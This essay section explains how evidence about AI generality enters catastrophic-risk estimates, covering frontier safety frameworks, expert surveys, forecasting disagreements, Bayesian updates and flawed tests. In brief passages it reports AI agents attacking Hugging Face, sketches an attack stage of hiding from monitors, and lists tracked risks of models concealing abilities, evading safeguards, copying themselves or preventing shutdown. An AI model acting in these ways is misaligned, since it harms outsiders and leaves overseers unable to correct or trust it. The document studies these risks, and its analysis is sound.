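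The prediction doesn't follow from the description, because a technology that spreads slowly at first can speed up later. Slow adoption also protects against some dangers better than others. It would give people more time to notice that they were losing influence over the economy, which could happen only as businesses and governments came to rely on AI. But a criminal with a downloaded model doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt it, and OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so that attack didn't depend on customers adopting them.

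## How evidence on generality enters risk estimates

Causing different catastrophes takes different abilities, so people who assess catastrophic risk rarely start from a single score for generality. AI companies set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities and check new models against them. A model can cross one of these thresholds while still far from human level at most work. Survey researchers and forecasters ask when AI will match people at nearly everything, and how likely a catastrophe is. Their forecasts can cover dangers that nobody has written a test for, but they rest on opinion.

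### Thresholds for particular abilities

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas. In each, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training real help in making a known weapon | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one |
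| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance |
| AI self-improvement | Amounts to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

None of these levels requires general ability. The trial in which novices attempted laboratory work tested roughly what the High level for biology describes. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has about doubled in speed, which is well short of OpenAI's fivefold threshold, although the two use different baselines.

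According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had not decided how it would respond to a Critical model when the framework came out, and it needed an answer within a year and a half. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It had rated earlier models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical, the first model to get that rating. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to a few vetted customers on November 5, is also rated Critical. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI says the model helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

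OpenAI has treated its leading models as High in biology since July 2025. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today".

In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework and that its new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review at each stage from training to release. The company now also uses safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards.

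Anthropic has moved away from fixed thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy paired levels of ability with required protections and promised a pause if Anthropic couldn't put them in place in time. In May 2025, Anthropic applied the third level of protection to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, relies on published risk reports, a safety roadmap and outside review. A report can consider several abilities together, but it leaves more to the company's judgment, and METR found that the February report on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion.

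Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets Critical Capability Levels, which call for the strictest measures. In April 2026, the company added lower Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are significant but not yet critical. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reaching one triggers an assessment and proportionate safeguards. The update also raised the security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-funded non-government groups.

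### Danger from a combination of abilities

Rating abilities one at a time can miss a danger that depends on several. Imagine an attack with four stages: talking an employee out of a password, breaking into the network, hiding from its monitors, and keeping the plan on track for weeks. Suppose a company raises the alarm when a model succeeds at any one stage 90% of the time. A model that succeeds at each stage half the time, independently, completes about 6% of attacks. If its successor succeeds at each stage 80% of the time, it completes 41%. The danger has grown nearly sevenfold and no alarm has gone off. (The numbers are invented.)

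OpenAI does watch for some of the missing capabilities. *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (Axios, 2025) reports that the company's "research" categories include whether a model can conceal its abilities, evade safeguards, copy itself or prevent a shutdown. But OpenAI has not set High and Critical levels for these categories, so a worrying result doesn't automatically trigger any action.

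The rules for choosing which risks to track leave other gaps. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Gradual loss of human influence might be impossible to remedy, but it would probably not qualify as measurable, because no test of a single model would reveal it.

Risk also depends on how a model behaves, not only on its ability. Two models might be equally good at hacking, but only one might attack outsiders without being asked. Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has demanded stronger evidence of aligned behavior during training. It also tests how reliably its monitors can detect bad behavior from a model's reasoning and actions.

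The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats jaggedness as a problem for testing in general and warns that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments: rules made too early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected. This dilemma is a reason to adopt policies that governments can tighten or relax as results come in, such as tracked levels below a critical one.

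### What AI researchers expect

The research group AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. It published the fourth round in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the team emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in six leading outlets in 2023. About 10% responded, and 1,580 people remained after screening.

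The survey asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as AI that can do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

| Survey | Year when high-level machine intelligence is 50% likely | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 5% |
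| 2023 | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 10% |

From 2022 to 2023, the expected date moved 12 years closer, but researchers' median estimate of catastrophic risk stayed the same. The date then moved only five years closer, and the median estimate doubled. Changes in researchers' forecasts of AI's abilities therefore don't fully explain the change in their risk estimates.

The median's doubling from 5% to 10% also overstates how much answers changed, since the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, so the median barely reached 10%. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a few respondents switching from 5% to 10% can move the median.

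Wording affects the dates even more. The survey's 50% date for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2098, 56 years after its 2042 date for every task. One would expect the two dates to be close, since an AI that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do any job. The survey team isn't sure why they differ so much. A risk estimate that uses the 2042 date should also mention the 2098 one.

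In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The researchers agreed more about other worries, with 83% considering the spread of false information a cause for substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

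The survey team thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. The answers also predate all the 2025 and 2026 models. Even so, a broad sample is better than one that overrepresents worried people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at a Harvard event on the subject nearly the same risk question, and their average answer before the event was 50.5%. The nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI companies, one of whom put the chance of extinction at about half and another at 10% or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade recruited them through its own contacts.

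Cybernews ran a more recent but small survey of 103 researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, and more than half thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough.

Studies also define "catastrophe" differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, consulted in late 2025, judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continued as usual. Because the risks overlap, they can't be treated as independent, which would make at least one catastrophe about 85% likely. The study's examples of a catastrophe include a financial loss of $100 billion, which is far less severe than extinction, so its figures can't be averaged with AI Impacts' 10%.

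### Whether disagreement about risk is disagreement about ability

If people disagreed about catastrophe only because they disagreed about what AI will be able to do, better benchmarks would bring them together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict, tested this idea in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). It brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in the subject, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. (Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting world events.)

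Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at most economically important mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen next. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most. Resolving one of the best cruxes was expected to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about 1 percentage point. Yet when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the groups' medians were 40% and 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm would come and how complete it would be.

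The institute now runs a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the panel began in June 2025 and that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. The median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%. However, the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

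Some of the panel's risk forecasts do depend on how capable AI becomes. A widely used index classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert expects about the same number in 2040, but gives roughly a 25% chance that two of the other eight will also become authoritarian if AI progress is rapid. Asking for both forecasts shows how much of a person's worry comes from expecting fast progress.

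People also disagree about automating AI research partly because they disagree about what AI can do. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more skeptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The sample is too small to show how common either view is.

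Short-term results may not settle even the disagreements about ability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted events in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. If people with short and long timelines expect similar results next year, those results will give neither side much reason to change its mind.

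### An update with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives a 30% chance that AI will reach broad parity with skilled people within five years. Then a new benchmark result appears that is twice as likely if AI will reach parity in that time as if it won't. The result doubles the odds from 3:7 to 6:7, which is a probability of 46%.

To get the total risk of catastrophe, she also needs the risk in each case:

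$$\text{total risk} = P \times r_{\text{parity}} + (1 - P) \times r_{\text{no parity}}$$

Here *P* is her belief that parity is coming, and the two *r* terms are the chances of catastrophe with and without it.

| Risk given parity | Risk without parity | Total before the result | Total after the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3.7% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 1% | 15.7% | 23.6% |

The benchmark result raises her risk estimate by 1.5 percentage points in the first row and 7.9 in the second. Changing the risk given parity from 10% to 50% adds 12 points before any result. If she became certain that parity was coming, her estimate in the first row would rise only to 10%, below the 15.7% of someone who thinks parity is unlikely but very dangerous. Two people can therefore agree about every benchmark and still disagree widely about risk, as Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups did.

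The size of the update depends on the difference between the two risks:

$$\text{change in total risk} = \text{change in } P \times (r_{\text{parity}} - r_{\text{no parity}})$$

Under the argument from narrowness, the risk without parity is zero, so benchmarks of generality have the largest possible effect on total risk. If narrow systems are also dangerous, perhaps because criminals can use them, total risk is higher but depends less on those benchmarks. If the risk without parity were 5% instead of 1%, total risk in the first row would be 6.5% before the evidence and 7.3% after it.

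The example also holds the two risks fixed, but as with Carlsmith's estimate, faster progress could raise the risk given parity. Evidence about safety directly affects the estimate of that risk. The attack on Hugging Face was some reason to raise it, and proof that monitors reliably catch misbehaving agents would be a reason to lower it.

### Flawed tests and rising scores

A high score should double the odds of parity only if the test works. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that systems score high on a sound test 80% of the time if parity is coming and 40% of the time if it isn't. A high score then doubles the odds, which raises the 30% belief to 46%, and a low score lowers it to 12.5%.

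Contamination, meaning training on the test's questions or close imitations, can produce a high score that overstates a model's ability, and weak elicitation can produce a low score that understates it. The table shows how belief in parity with humans should change if there is an even chance that one of these flaws determines the score regardless of the model's ability.

| Test | Belief after a high score | Belief after a low score |
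|---|---|---|
| Sound | 46% | 12.5% |
| Even chance that contamination guarantees a high score | 36% | 12.5% |
| Even chance that weak elicitation guarantees a low score | 46% | 24% |

Contamination can raise a model's score, and weak elicitation can lower it. A low score is therefore still evidence of weak ability even if the model may have trained on the test, and a high score is still evidence of strong ability even if the setup was poor. Risk assessors should look hardest for contamination when a score is high and for weak elicitation when it is low.

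When a test measures a dangerous ability, a falsely low score is a more serious mistake than a falsely high one, because it can lead a company to release a model without the safeguards it needs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that 7 of the 12 developers' policies it covers, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, address elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities during testing.

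A score's trend matters as well as its level. Imagine two tests on which the best system scores 16%. On one, the score has been 16% for three years despite much better models. On the other, it was 4% a year ago, so the odds of success have multiplied by about 4.6. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the score would reach 47% next year and 80% the year after. The flat score is evidence of either an obstacle that better models haven't overcome or a fault in the test. The rising score is a reason to prepare now, though a weaker one if testers also improved the harness. They did so while the Remote Labor Index's top score rose from 2.5% to 15.8%.
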